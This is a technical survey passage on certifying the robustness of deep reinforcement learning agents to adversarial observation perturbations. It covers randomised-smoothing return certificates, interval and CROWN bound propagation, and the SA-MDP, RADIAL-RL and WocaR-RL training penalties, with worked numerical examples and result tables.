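The main stage of the proof works backwards from the end of the episode. Gaussian noise has the same spread in every direction, so the last perturbation affects the worst-case probability only through its length, and the proof can rotate it to point along the first coordinate. Its length depends only on how much budget the adversary spent earlier. At the second-to-last step, the last two perturbations can therefore be treated as one fixed shift, and by Pythagoras its length equals the budget remaining at that step. A single perturbation of this length at the second-to-last step gives the same worst-case probability. Repeating this replacement for each earlier step moves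 the whole budget into the first coordinate of the first observation.

The density ratio shows why an adversary gains nothing by adapting in the worst case. The ratio depends on the perturbations only through the sum of the products εᵢ·ηᵢ, where ηᵢ is the total offset that noise and perturbation add at step i. Without an attack, each product is Gaussian with variance σ²‖εᵢ‖² once the past is known. The squared lengths always add up to B², so the sum is Gaussian with variance σ²B² however the adversary divides its budget.

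We now only need to compare two bell curves whose centres are B apart. The worst event is that the first coordinate of the first offset is below σΦ⁻¹(p). Moving the curve by B towards that threshold reduces the event's probability from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

Using the whole perturbation budget on the first observation is the worst case over all conceivable games. Kumar and colleagues point out that it need not be the strongest attack in a particular game. In Pong, for example, a perturbation of the first frame would usually be wasted.

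### A game that meets the bound exactly

Kumar and colleagues also construct a game in which the certified probability is exact. The game has one step and two actions, one of which wins. The policy takes the winning action whenever the first coordinate of the noisy observation is less than σΦ⁻¹(p) above its true value. With p = 0.95 and σ = 0.2, this margin is 0.33, and the noise stays below it 95 per cent of the time. A perturbation of 0.2 reduces the margin to 0.13, so the policy wins 74 per cent of the time, which matches the formula.

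Therefore, no formula that uses only p, B and σ can give a stronger guarantee. Getting one requires extra information about the game or the policy, such as how long the effect of a wrong action lasts.

### From the distribution of returns to the mean

The same theorem also bounds the average return. If the return is never negative, its mean is the area under the curve that gives the probability of exceeding each threshold. Lowering every point on this curve according to the theorem's formula produces a new curve, and the area under it is a certified lower bound on the mean.

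Suppose a policy always scores 0, 100 or 200. It scores at least 100 in 99 per cent of episodes and 200 in 90 per cent, so its mean is 189. With B = σ, the guaranteed percentages are 91 and 61, so the certified mean is 152.

In practice the probabilities are estimated from a finite number of simulated episodes. Kumar and colleagues use the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which simultaneously bounds the error at all thresholds. For 10,000 episodes and 95 per cent confidence, the margin is 0.014. This margin weakens the guarantee much more when the probability is near 1 than when it is near one half. If a policy succeeds in all 10,000 episodes, the lower bound on its success probability is p = 0.986, and with B = 2σ its certified success rate is only 0.58.

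In Cartpole, where the policy earns one point for each step that it keeps a pole upright, they instead estimate the probability of surviving to each of the 200 steps separately. They use the Clopper–Pearson method, which is much more precise for probabilities near 0 and 1. If every sampled episode survives to a given step, the lower bound on that probability is 0.9992, even at the strict confidence level needed for 200 simultaneous estimates. The certified rate in the same example is then 0.87. The measured improvement in Cartpole was small.

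The certified mean is an average over the noise, the environment's randomness and the starting states in the simulations. A certified success rate of 0.74 allows failure in up to 26 per cent of attacked episodes.

### Why long episodes are hard to certify

If the perturbation can have size 0.02 at every step, covering H steps requires a total budget of B = 0.02√H, which grows with the length of the episode. The table uses σ = 0.2. The last column applies to a policy that succeeds in all 10,000 test episodes, with p estimated by the Clopper–Pearson method at 95 per cent confidence.

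| Steps | B | B/σ | Certified success, p = 0.95 | Certified success, perfect record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| 400 | 0.40 | 2.0 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| 900 | 0.60 | 3.0 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| 2,100 | 0.92 | 4.6 | 0.002 | 0.12 |

For p = 0.95, keeping the guarantee at 0.74 over 900 steps would require noise of 0.6 instead of 0.2, because the noise must grow with the square root of the episode's length. Few policies can still succeed with observations that noisy.

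Kumar and colleagues ran into this problem in Pong. Their method worked on a version that ends after one point, which takes about 100 steps. But in the full game, where the winner needs 21 points and an episode lasts at least 2,100 steps, the smoothed agent's certified score was no longer higher than the score of an ordinary agent under attack.

The worst case in the proof is a game where one early perturbation can ruin all later rewards. Pong is very different because only the paddle positions and the ball's momentum carry over from one round to the next. An attacker who uses the whole budget on one round usually makes the agent lose one point, but the certificate has to allow for the agent losing all the points together.

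If the rounds were independent, the theorem could certify each one separately. A limit of 0.02 per step gives the adversary a budget of 0.2 in each 100-step round. An agent that wins each round 95 per cent of the time without attack would then win at least 74 per cent of them under attack, or about 15 out of 21 on average. Treating the match as a single event with the same 95 per cent success rate gives a certified probability of only 0.002. Real rounds are loosely connected, so the round-by-round calculation is not a strict proof, but it shows how much weaker the general theorem's guarantee is because it does not use the structure of the game.

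### Tests in four environments

Kumar and colleagues certified smoothed agents in Cartpole, one-round Pong, Freeway and Mountain Car, running 10,000 episodes for each certificate. They added noise both during training and afterwards. In Mountain Car, the policy chooses the car's acceleration from a continuous range and succeeds if the car reaches its destination within 999 steps. The return certificate applies to continuous actions without change.

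The agents in these tests choose actions based on several recent observations. The adversary can perturb each observation only once, when it arrives, and the altered version stays in the agent's memory. The Atari games also randomly repeat the agent's actions. Without this randomness, an agent could memorise a winning sequence and ignore the screen, which would make it immune to perturbed observations.

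For comparison, the researchers attacked agents trained and run without noise. To conserve its budget, the attack changes an observation only when it can make the agent choose an action with a much lower estimated value than the best one, and it stops as soon as the agent's choice switches.

In one-round Pong and Cartpole, the smoothed agents' certified returns were higher than the ordinary agents' measured returns under this attack. The certificate is a lower limit on the smoothed agent's worst-case return, and the attack gives an upper limit on the ordinary agent's, so the smoothed agent must be more robust at those budgets, apart from sampling error. Kumar and colleagues don't claim the same for Freeway or Mountain Car.

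The advantage in Cartpole depends partly on the choice of agent. The main comparison uses agents that receive five observations at a time, each made up of four numbers. An ordinary agent that received only the latest observation was much harder to attack, although at large attack budgets its score still fell below the score certified for its smoothed version.

Attacks on the smoothed agents did far less damage than the certificates allow. Kumar and colleagues can't tell whether the certificates are loose or the attacks are weak. Their attack averages over 128 noise samples to find a perturbation that usually changes the action, but the agent acts on a single noise sample that the attacker can't predict.

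### Three bounds for a perturbation at every step

Wu and colleagues assume that each step's perturbation is at most ε, which allows a total of ε√H over an episode of H steps. They derive three return certificates from this limit.

Their expectation bound applies the Lipschitz argument for smoothed Q-values to the whole episode. The input is now the complete sequence of perturbations, and the output is the return, which lies between J_min and J_max. The certified mean is

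unattacked mean − (J_max − J_min) · √(2/π) · ε√H/σ.

If a policy wins 95 per cent of the time, with a reward of 1 for winning and 0 for losing, and ε√H = σ, this bound gives 0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15, whereas the formula of Kumar and colleagues gives 0.74. The constant behind the 0.80 is twice as large as necessary, and halving it raises the bound to 0.55. The rest of the gap arises because the Lipschitz bound uses the steepest possible slope throughout, as it did for the certified radius. Wu and colleagues take J_min and J_max from the game's specification, which may give a much wider range than the returns the policy achieves, and they call the bound too loose for practical use.

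The percentile bound avoids this range. To certify the p-th percentile of the attacked returns, it uses a lower percentile of the unattacked ones, namely

p′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε√H/σ).

When ε√H = σ, p′ for the median is 16 per cent, so the median score under attack is at least the 16th percentile of the unattacked scores. In the win-or-lose example that percentile is a win, so the median under attack is also a win. When ε√H = 2σ, p′ falls to 2.3 per cent. The score at that percentile is a loss, so the bound gives no useful guarantee.

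The number of simulated episodes also limits this method. Wu and colleagues use 10,000 episodes and 95 per cent confidence, so the lowest percentile they can estimate is about the 0.03rd. For their 500-step Atari episodes, this means they can certify the median only against perturbations of up to about 0.15σ per step.

Both bounds hold against adaptive attackers, although Wu and colleagues say that neither does. Their proof treats the noise as a sequence fixed in advance, but both bounds also follow from the theorem of Kumar and colleagues. That theorem also gives an upper limit on the probability of a low return, and setting B = ε√H in it produces exactly the percentile formula. Averaging this limit over all thresholds gives the expectation bound.

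The third method searches through every sequence of actions that the adversary could cause. It certifies the policy that averages Q-values over many noisy copies of each observation. At each state, it computes one radius for the second-best action, another for the third-best, and so on. If these radii are 0.05 and 0.20, a perturbation of size 0.10 could make the policy take the second-best action but not the third-best. The search tries both the best and second-best actions in the simulator, continues from each resulting state, and records the lowest return on any branch. It then increases ε to the next value at which a new action becomes possible and extends the tree. The tree includes every action the adversary could cause at each step, so the result also covers adaptive attacks.

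This bound applies to the worst episode instead of an average, but only in a deterministic environment with one fixed starting state. Wu and colleagues fix the random seed of the Atari games to make them deterministic. These conditions are a serious restriction, because an agent in such an environment could memorise a sequence of actions and ignore its observations.

The tree can also grow exponentially. If the adversary can choose between two actions at each of 10 points in an episode, there are up to 1,024 sequences to check, and with 30 such points there are up to about a billion. Wu and colleagues limit the search to 200 steps in the Atari games and 10 in Cartpole and the highway simulator. They also stop following a branch once its return exceeds the lowest found so far. This is valid only if later rewards cannot be negative, so they changed the penalty for losing a ball to zero.

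The statistical confidence falls as the search grows. Wu and colleagues give it as (1 − α)ᴺ, where N is the number of states at which an attack could change the action. They expect N to be small in practice, but with their α of 0.05, 14 such states bring the confidence below 50 per cent. To keep the confidence high, a large search would need a much smaller α at each state, and so more noise samples or smaller radii.

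In the experiments, RADIAL ranked first on Freeway and the convex-relaxation version of SA-MDP ranked first on Pong, both in the tree search and by certified radius. The Pong certificates were useful only with little noise and very small perturbations. Over a wide range of ε, the lowest return from the search equalled the return under an actual attack, which shows that the certificate is exact at those values. Some of these matches are trivial, because when ε is below the smallest radius in an episode, no action can change and both figures equal the ordinary return.

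### Bounds from distances between distributions

*ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2024) certifies the mean return differently. It treats the attack as replacing the distribution p of unattacked episodes with another distribution q. It measures how far q is from p with an f-divergence, which is the average of f(q/p) over unattacked episodes, where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The method then finds the lowest mean return over all distributions within a given divergence of p. This set includes every distribution that an allowed attack can produce, so the result is a valid lower bound on the mean return under attack, although the set also includes many distributions that no allowed attack can produce.

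The search over distributions reduces to a convex problem with two unknown numbers. Any values give a valid bound, and the best values give the highest one. Mu and colleagues choose the values using 1,000 episodes, then compute the certificate from 10,000 new episodes, with a margin for sampling error.

For ℓ2 perturbations, they report tighter bounds than those of Kumar and colleagues in Cartpole and Freeway. The improvement was largest in Freeway and at larger budgets, and shrank as the noise increased. They also offer a proof that their bound is never weaker, but it treats the probabilities of exceeding successive thresholds as weights that add up to 1. These probabilities don't generally add up to 1, since a policy that always achieves the top score exceeds every threshold with probability 1.

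If the return distribution is known exactly, no valid method based on that distribution can beat the area calculation. The one-step game above extends to one where the return falls in stages as the first noise coordinate rises. A shift of B then lowers the probability of exceeding each threshold by exactly the certified amount, so the certified mean equals the true mean. The reported improvement must therefore come from how the methods handle a finite sample. The fixed margin that weakens the bound so much near a probability of 1 is a plausible cause, but the published comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

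Mu and colleagues say that their certificates cover adaptive adversaries, but their argument places the entire budget in the first observation "to simplify the analysis". On its face, this covers only an attacker who perturbs that observation and no others. Kumar and colleagues derive the first-step attack in a proof instead of assuming it, and their proof can supply the missing step. It shows that the density ratio has the same distribution for every adversary that spends the full budget. An f-divergence depends only on that distribution, so the value computed for the first-step attack is also correct for an adaptive one, and the ℓ2 certificates hold.

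The extension to ℓ1 perturbations adds less than it seems to. A perturbation's ℓ2 size is never larger than its ℓ1 size, so the ordinary ℓ2 certificate already covers the same attacks. The extension uses the total variation distance, which is the largest change in the probability of any event. Li and colleagues give the same limit on this distance as for a single noisy decision, 2Φ(ε/(2σ)) − 1. (The version printed in *ReCePS* can't be right, because it is not zero when the perturbation is zero.) For ε = σ the limit is 0.38, which reduces a success rate of 0.95 to a certified 0.57. The ℓ2 certificate guarantees 0.74 in the same case.

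*ReCePS* also certifies policies against an adversary that changes actions directly, up to a limited number of times. The policy sometimes takes a random action other than its preferred one, because noise in the observations doesn't help against this adversary. Suppose the policy chooses between two actions and takes the less preferred one 20 per cent of the time. If the adversary can swap the preference at one step before the random choice, any sequence of actions becomes at most four times as likely as it was without the swap, so a failure rate of 5 per cent can rise to at most 20 per cent. Mu and colleagues tested this in Cartpole and found that more randomness improved robustness.

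### Return certificates since 2025

CAMP, Wang and colleagues' method for training policies with larger certified radii, uses the certificate developed by Kumar and colleagues, which combines the adaptive lemma with the distribution of returns under a total ℓ2 budget. The higher certified returns reported for CAMP therefore come from better policies, not a stronger theorem.

Li and colleagues, in their 2026 paper, extend the method of Mu and colleagues to users who dislike risk. They replace the mean return with

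(1/β) log E[exp(βR)],

where R is the return and β is negative. For small β this is roughly the mean plus β/2 times the variance, so it penalises variable returns. A policy that scores 120 in nine episodes out of ten and 0 in the tenth has a mean of 108. With β = −0.02 its value is only 85, less than that of a policy that always scores 100.

Li and colleagues assume that the adversary perturbs only the initial state. They cite Kumar and colleagues, whose proof justifies this assumption for ℓ1 and ℓ2 perturbations, as it does for *ReCePS*. But Li and colleagues state their result for every finite p-norm. When p is greater than 2, an adversary with a fixed p-norm budget can achieve a larger total ℓ2 length by spreading its perturbations over many steps. For p = 4 and 200 steps, the length can be almost four times what a single step allows. A certificate based only on the initial state would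 not cover such attacks.

Their experiments examine how to train a policy that will have a good certificate, using Cartpole, a lunar landing simulation and a machine replacement problem. Policies trained to avoid risk generally had higher certified returns than those trained only to maximise mean return, especially at larger perturbation budgets. This held even when the certificate was for the mean return.

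The Gaussian formula suggests why. Suppose one policy scores 120 with probability 0.90 and 0 otherwise, while another always scores 100. Training to maximise the mean favours the first, which averages 108. With a perturbation budget of B = σ, however, its guaranteed chance of scoring 120 falls to 0.61, and its certified mean drops to 73. The second policy's certified return stays at 100, because an event with probability 1 remains certain at any budget. In the experiments, though, too much risk aversion made the policies so cautious that both their ordinary and certified returns fell.

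## How do penalties built on proved output ranges work?

Randomised smoothing certifies a policy that acts on noisy observations, but does not show how sensitive the underlying network is. Other methods analyse the network directly and find a range that each output must stay within for a given set of observations, such as every image whose pixels each differ from the current image by at most one grey level. They use no random samples, so the range holds with certainty. SA-MDP, RADIAL-RL and WocaR-RL, whose agents appeared in the smoothing experiments, use these ranges in the training loss.

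### Passing a box through the layers

Interval bound propagation (IBP) represents the possible inputs of a layer as a box, with a lowest and a highest value for each input. Suppose the inputs lie within r of a centre m, where m and r are vectors, and the layer computes Wx + b. Its outputs then lie within |W|r of Wm + b, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The usual activation function, relu(z) = max(0, z), never decreases, so applying it to both ends of a range gives the range of the result. Repeating these steps up to the last layer gives ranges for the Q-values or the motor commands. The calculation takes only two passes through the network, as *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2019) points out.

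The ranges are always valid, but they can be much too wide. Consider a network with one input and two hidden neurons that both compute relu(x), whose output is the difference between them:

f(x) = relu(x) − relu(x).

The output is always 0. For inputs from 0.9 to 1.1, IBP gives each neuron the range 0.9 to 1.1. It then subtracts the highest value from the lowest and the lowest from the highest, which gives an output range of −0.2 to 0.2. IBP tracks each neuron's range but doesn't track that the two neurons always have the same value. Its output range therefore covers cases where one neuron is at 1.1 and the other is at 0.9, which no input can produce.

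This happens at every layer of a deep network, and the excess width from one layer carries into the next. Q-networks are especially affected because they compute all action values from the same hidden neurons. If a perturbation raises two Q-values by 5 each, their order stays the same, but ranges computed separately for the two values may overlap.

### Why training tightens the range

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) found in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* that IBP's bounds can be weak for networks in general, but that a network trained against them can adapt until they are tight. If the two neurons in the example instead had output weights of 3 and −2, the network would compute 3relu(x) − 2relu(x), which equals x for positive inputs. The true range would be 0.9 to 1.1, but IBP would return 0.5 to 1.5, five times as wide. With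 weights of 1 and 0, the network would compute the same function and IBP's range would be exact. A penalty on the width of IBP's range pushes the weights towards 1 and 0, and the policy's behaviour need not change.

Some useful functions depend on cancellation between terms, however. The function relu(x) − 2relu(x − 1) + relu(x − 2) rises to a peak at x = 1 and is 0 from x = 2 onwards. For inputs from 2.9 to 3.1 its output is 0, yet IBP returns −0.4 to 0.4. Training against the bound discourages such a network even where its output doesn't change, so the penalty can rule out good policies as well as sensitive ones.

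Early in training, the ranges are often so wide that a penalty on them would outweigh the ordinary loss. Training therefore usually begins with the ordinary loss alone, then slowly increases the weight of the penalty and the perturbation size ε. According to *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, the outcome is sensitive to this schedule, and finding a good schedule for new data can take extensive experiments.

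### Straight lines instead of boxes

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduced CROWN, which tracks how each neuron depends on the input. It bounds each neuron's activation function between two straight lines. If the input z of a relu ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, the upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l) and the lower line is αz, for some slope α between 0 and 1. CROWN substitutes these lines backwards from the output to the observation, so that contributions from different neurons can cancel before it inserts the range of inputs.

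On inputs from 0.9 to 1.1, relu(x) equals x, so both lines coincide with it. The output of the first example becomes x − x, and the bound is exactly 0. When the input range includes zero, the terms cancel only partly. For inputs from −1 to 1, IBP gives an output range of −1 to 1, and so does CROWN with α = 0 or α = 1. With α = 0.5, the two lines are parallel and 0.5 apart, so the range shrinks to −0.5 to 0.5. *Neural Network Certification Informed Power System Transient Stability Preventive Control* (2024) describes a variant called α-CROWN, which finds such slopes by gradient ascent.

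CROWN takes more computation than IBP because the range of every neuron must be computed before the lines can be drawn. *Certified but Private* (2026) describes a version that goes through the layers in order and runs a separate backward pass for each. A common compromise for training is to use IBP for the hidden neurons and a single backward pass from the output.

### The penalties of SA-MDP

In their 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues prove that the value a policy loses to an adversary is limited by the largest change in its action distribution. They turn this change into a penalty R, which training adds to the ordinary loss with a weight κ. For a Q-network the penalty is

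R = Σₛ max{ max [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a\*)], −c }.

The sum runs over the states s in a training batch, and a\* is the action the network chooses at s. The inner maximum covers every allowed observation ŝ in B(s) and every other action a. This maximum is negative as long as a\* scores higher than every other action under all allowed perturbations. Once its smallest lead reaches the small constant c, the penalty for that state stops falling and no longer pushes the network to widen the lead.

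For PPO, the network outputs the mean μ(s) of a Gaussian distribution of commands, with a covariance matrix C that is the same in every state. The penalty is

R = ½ Σₛ max (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ C⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s)),

where the maximum is again over ŝ in B(s). Each term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. With a single motor it is half the squared shift of the mean, measured in standard deviations. If the pendulum's torque has a standard deviation of 0.5 and a perturbation moves its mean by 0.1, the divergence is 0.02.

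Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), another algorithm for continuous actions, learns a policy π that outputs the command itself. Its penalty is

R = (√(2/π)/σ) Σₛ max ‖π(ŝ) − π(s)‖₂,

where the π under the square root is the number. The constant σ is the standard deviation of Gaussian noise on the command, which the derivation introduces because the distributions at s and ŝ would otherwise not overlap. The factor in front is twice what the usual definition of total variation distance gives, but κ multiplies the whole penalty, so the error has no practical effect.

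Finding these maxima exactly is impractical, so Zhang and colleagues offer two substitutes. The sampled version searches B(s) for a damaging observation, using projected gradient descent for Q-networks and Langevin dynamics for PPO and DDPG. Langevin dynamics adds random noise to each gradient step, which the PPO search needs because it starts at ŝ = s, where the gradient of the penalty is zero. The convex-relaxation version replaces the maximum with a proved upper bound, computed by combining IBP with a backward pass. For Q-networks, it bounds the difference Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a\*) instead of bounding each value separately, which lets shared terms cancel.

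A low relaxed penalty proves that perturbing the observation cannot change the policy's output much at that state, given the network's current weights. A low sampled penalty doesn't prove this because the search, like any attack, can miss the most damaging observation.

Zhang and colleagues tested PPO policies on three simulated robots with five attacks. The perturbation sizes are ℓ∞ limits on normalised observations. Each entry gives the average return without an attack, then the return under the most damaging attack.

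| Robot and perturbation size | Standard PPO | SA-PPO, sampled | SA-PPO, convex relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 0.075 | 3,168 → 734 | 3,523 → 1,403 | 3,704 → 1,224 |
| Walker, 0.05 | 4,620 → 914 | 4,912 → 2,468 | 4,487 → 2,076 |
| Humanoid, 0.075 | 5,271 → 884 | 6,624 → 6,074 | 6,401 → 4,690 |

Both penalties help a great deal under attack, and the sampled one, though it proves less, did better on all three robots. Each entry describes a single trained agent, so some of the difference between the two versions may be luck. The advantage over standard PPO is better supported, because Zhang and colleagues repeated the training at least 15 times per robot and most SA-PPO agents again did better under attack. With DDPG, the sampled version had the higher return under attack on three of five tasks, but on an inverted pendulum the convex version still scored the full 1,000 points and the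 sampled version only 423.

### RADIAL's loss for overlapping ranges

Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, start from the observation that a change of action does no harm if the new action is just as good. Their method, RADIAL-RL, minimises

L = κL_nom + (1 − κ)L_adv,

where L_nom is the ordinary loss of the learning algorithm and L_adv the adversarial loss. A larger κ here means less weight on robustness, the opposite of its role in SA-MDP. They use 0.8 for Q-networks and 0.5 for PPO.

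For a Q-network, let a be the action taken in the training data, and let Q_lo and Q_hi be the ends of the IBP range for perturbations up to ε. The adversarial loss is the average over the data of

Σ_y D(y) · max(0, Q_hi(s, y) − Q_lo(s, a) + ½D(y)),

where y runs over the actions and D(y) = max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, y)) is the amount by which a is better than y. Suppose two pendulum actions have values of −150 and −152, and perturbations can move each by up to 0.7. The better action never falls below −150.7 and the other never rises above −151.3, so the choice is already certain. But the loss asks for a gap of 1 between the ranges, half the difference in value, and the gap is only 0.6. The term is therefore 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, and it reaches zero when the ranges shrink to ±0.5. If the two actions had equal values, D would be 0 and their ranges could overlap freely.

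Oikarinen and colleagues criticise SA-MDP for requiring a fixed lead of 1 even when the true Q-values differ by less. The network can then meet the requirement only by pushing its Q-values apart, and in a Freeway episode the SA-MDP agent consistently overestimated them. RADIAL's relative margin avoids this but needs careful tuning. In RoadRunner without an attack, the agent scored 44,495 with a factor of ½, 20,385 with ¼ and 4,870 with ¾.

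A continuous command has no list of rival actions to compare, so RADIAL uses a different loss with PPO. Standard PPO raises the probability of commands that did better than expected and lowers the probability of those that did worse. It works with ρ, the ratio of a command's new probability density to its old one. RADIAL replaces the new density with its worst value under perturbation, which is the lowest possible for a good command and the highest possible for a bad one. With this worst-case ratio ρ̂ and the advantage A, which measures how much better than expected the command was, the loss is

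L_adv = −E[min(ρ̂A, clip(ρ̂, 1 − h, 1 + h)A)],

where clipping keeps the ratio within h of 1. This is an upper bound on the ordinary PPO loss under any allowed perturbation of the observations in the batch. Oikarinen and colleagues tried a similar upper bound for Q-networks, but it performed worse, scoring 21.75 in Freeway compared with 33.2 for the overlap loss. A later curriculum method, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* (2022), also builds on the overlap version.

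For the Atari games, RADIAL starts from a Q-network trained normally for 6 million steps. It then trains the network with the combined loss for another 4.5 million steps, raising ε smoothly from 0 to 1/255 (one grey level) over the first 4 million. The table compares the resulting agents with the convex version of SA-MDP, also trained for 1/255. The attack uses projected gradient descent on every frame, and the last column gives the share of visited states in which the bounds prove that the action cannot change.

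| Game | Agent | No attack | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 | Actions certified at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | SA-MDP | 1,238 | 1,237 | 1,213 | 1,130 | 97.6% |
| | RADIAL | 1,350 | 1,350 | 1,348 | 1,183 | 98.1% |
| Freeway | SA-MDP | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.1 | 27.7 | 100% |
| | RADIAL | 33.2 | 33.4 | 33.4 | 29.1 | 99.8% |
| Pong | SA-MDP | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | −19.8 | 100% |
| | RADIAL | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 89.4% |
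| RoadRunner | SA-MDP | 45,870 | 44,300 | 20,170 | 3,350 | 60.2% |
| | RADIAL | 44,495 | 44,445 | 39,560 | 23,820 | 99.4% |

At the perturbation size used in training, neither agent's score falls much. RADIAL's advantage appears at larger sizes, which the certificates in the last column don't cover. At 1/255, standard Q-networks scored zero or the minimum in three of the games and 29.5 in BankHeist. RADIAL also took less time to train, 17 hours compared with 35 for SA-MDP, partly because it works with plain IBP. SA-MDP scored zero in BankHeist when Oikarinen and colleagues trained it with those looser bounds.

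In the robot simulations, RADIAL outperformed SA-PPO on Walker and Hopper, but these tests used only one attack, which uses the perturbation that changes the command most. Zhang and colleagues found that the convex SA-PPO agent scored 3,443 points on Hopper under that attack, but only 1,236 under another that first learned which commands are bad for the robot in the long run. RADIAL's 3,252 points on Hopper at the same perturbation size may therefore be far above its true worst case.

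### WocaR's estimate of the worst-case return

Both SA-MDP and RADIAL penalise sensitivity one state at a time, so they can't steer an agent away from a route where one wrong step is fatal. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, add an estimate of the return under the worst attack. Ordinary Q-learning assumes that the agent will take the best action in the next state. Their method, WocaR-RL, assumes the worst action that an adversary could cause there:

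Q_w(s, a) = E[R(s, a) + γ min Q_w(s′, a′)],

where the minimum covers every action a′ that some allowed perturbation of s′ could make the policy choose. If three pendulum actions have worst-case values of −150, −152 and −190, and a perturbation can only cause the first two, the calculation continues with −152. If the perturbation can also cause the third, it continues with −190.

Liang and colleagues prove that this equation has a unique solution, which is exactly the policy's value under the strongest attack. They compute output ranges and treat every action that the ranges do not rule out as possible. This set may include actions that no perturbation can cause. Adding actions to the set cannot raise the minimum, so solving the equation with this set gives a lower bound on the worst-case value.

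In practice, a neural network learns Q_w from recorded experience by minimising the average squared difference between Q_w(s, a) and r + γ min Q_w(s′, a′), where r is the recorded reward. The trained network may not solve the equation exactly. For continuous commands, the method also searches for the minimum by gradient descent, which may stop above the true minimum. The inequality is therefore guaranteed only for the exact solution. In the experiments, the network's estimate rose and fell with the reward under the strongest attack, though on a different scale.

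The policy then minimises

L = L_RL + κ₁L_wst + κ₂L_reg.

L_RL is the ordinary loss. L_wst is minus the average of Σₐ π(a|s)Q_w(s, a), so minimising it favours actions with a high worst-case value. L_reg is a penalty like SA-MDP's, the average of the product of w(s) and the largest change in the action distribution over B(s). The weight w(s) is the difference between the highest and lowest Q-values in state s, which in Pong is large when the ball is close to the paddle.

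Liang and colleagues tested Q-networks at 3/255 with PA-AD, an attack learned by reinforcement learning, like the adversary in Zhang and colleagues' 2021 paper.

| Agent | Pong, PA-AD | BankHeist, no attack | BankHeist, gradient attack | BankHeist, PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-MDP | 18.7 | 1,245 | 1,176 | 489 |
| RADIAL | 13.2 | 1,178 | 1,176 | 508 |
| WocaR | 19.7 | 1,220 | 1,214 | 754 |

The gradient attack hardly affected any of the three agents in BankHeist, but PA-AD reduced the scores of SA-MDP and RADIAL by more than half. WocaR, trained for 18 hours, lost about 38 per cent. RADIAL's score without an attack was lower here than the 1,350 in its own paper, so this may not have been its best version. These results are consistent with the certificates in the previous table, because those cover perturbations of one grey level and this attack used three.

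On Walker, WocaR's worst-case return was 20 per cent higher than that of the best method that trains against a learned attacker, and WocaR used about half as many training samples. The later attack by Sun and colleagues, which could change each pixel by almost 13 grey levels, cut RADIAL's Atari score by more than three quarters.

### What the trained network proves

A low penalty at the end of training proves nothing about observations outside the training batches. Even for observations in those batches, the weights have usually changed since the penalty was computed, and the average can be low even when a few states have high penalties. Certifying the policy at a particular observation requires running the bound calculation on the finished network. For a Q-network, the calculation must show that Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a\*) stays below zero for every action a other than a\* and every ŝ in B(s).

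A controller could run this check at every step, even though it receives only the perturbed observation. If that observation is within ε of the true one, checking all observations within ε of it also covers the true one. When the check succeeds, the policy therefore takes the same action as it would with perfect sensors.

A low sampled penalty guarantees little, as the two versions of SA-MDP show. In Pong, the convex and sampled agents both won every point under a gradient attack of size 1/255, but the bounds certified all of the convex agent's actions and none of the sampled agent's. The sampled agents had no certified actions in the other three games either, although the one in BankHeist still scored 1,006 points under attack, down from 1,245. The lack of certified actions does not show that the sampled agents are fragile, since their networks never learned to keep the output ranges narrow.

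If every action in an episode is certified, the return is certified too. Zhang and colleagues certified the return this way in Pong, but only for the starting conditions they tested.

For continuous commands, the bound calculation gives an upper limit on how far the command can move. On Hopper, with perturbations of up to 0.075, the average limit was 0.050 for SA-DDPG and 2.6 for standard DDPG. Zhang and colleagues used the tighter CROWN bounds for the standard network and plain IBP for SA-DDPG, so the choice of bound does not explain the improvement. Part of the improvement may still come from the network being easier to bound rather than from the policy being less sensitive. For PPO, the limit on the divergence fell from 32 to 0.12 on Hopper and from 925,140 to 3.5 on Humanoid. Two Gaussians with a divergence of 3.5 overlap by less than a fifth, so the Humanoid certificate still allows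 an almost complete change of behaviour.

A tight limit on the command did not guarantee a good return. The SA-DDPG agent on Hopper, with a limit of 0.050, fell from 3,128 points to 1,202 under attack. The agent on the inverted pendulum had a much looser limit, 0.787 out of a command range of 2, but lost no points.

### Greedy worst-case reward

The share of certified actions has a similar weakness, because it counts every state equally. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore propose the greedy worst-case reward, which is measured in points. At each step, the method uses the output ranges to list the actions that a perturbation might cause, takes the one with the lowest Q-value, collects the reward and continues from the resulting state. This requires one run per episode, unlike an exhaustive search such as Wu and colleagues'.

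The result is not a proved lower bound on the return. The action with the lowest Q-value may not begin the worst sequence, since Q-values are the network's estimates of the return if no attack follows. The measure can also be too pessimistic, because the list may include actions that no perturbation can cause. Oikarinen and colleagues compared it with an exhaustive search on the first 80 frames of Freeway, checking whether the agent reached its first point. At three perturbation sizes the two methods agreed in every episode. At two others they agreed in 37 of 40 episodes, and the greedy measure was too optimistic in the remaining three. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because a short task with a single reward offers few chances for a greedy choice to go wrong.

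Greedy worst-case reward reveals differences that gradient attacks miss. In RoadRunner, SA-MDP still scored 44,300 under a gradient attack at 1/255, but its greedy worst-case reward was zero, while RADIAL's was 45,770. In Pong, a standard agent trained with A3C, another reinforcement learning algorithm, won every point under the gradient attack but lost every point under the greedy measure. RADIAL won every point under both, even though 10.6 per cent of its actions in Pong had no certificate. Oikarinen and colleagues give such cases as the reason to measure reward as well as the share of certified actions.

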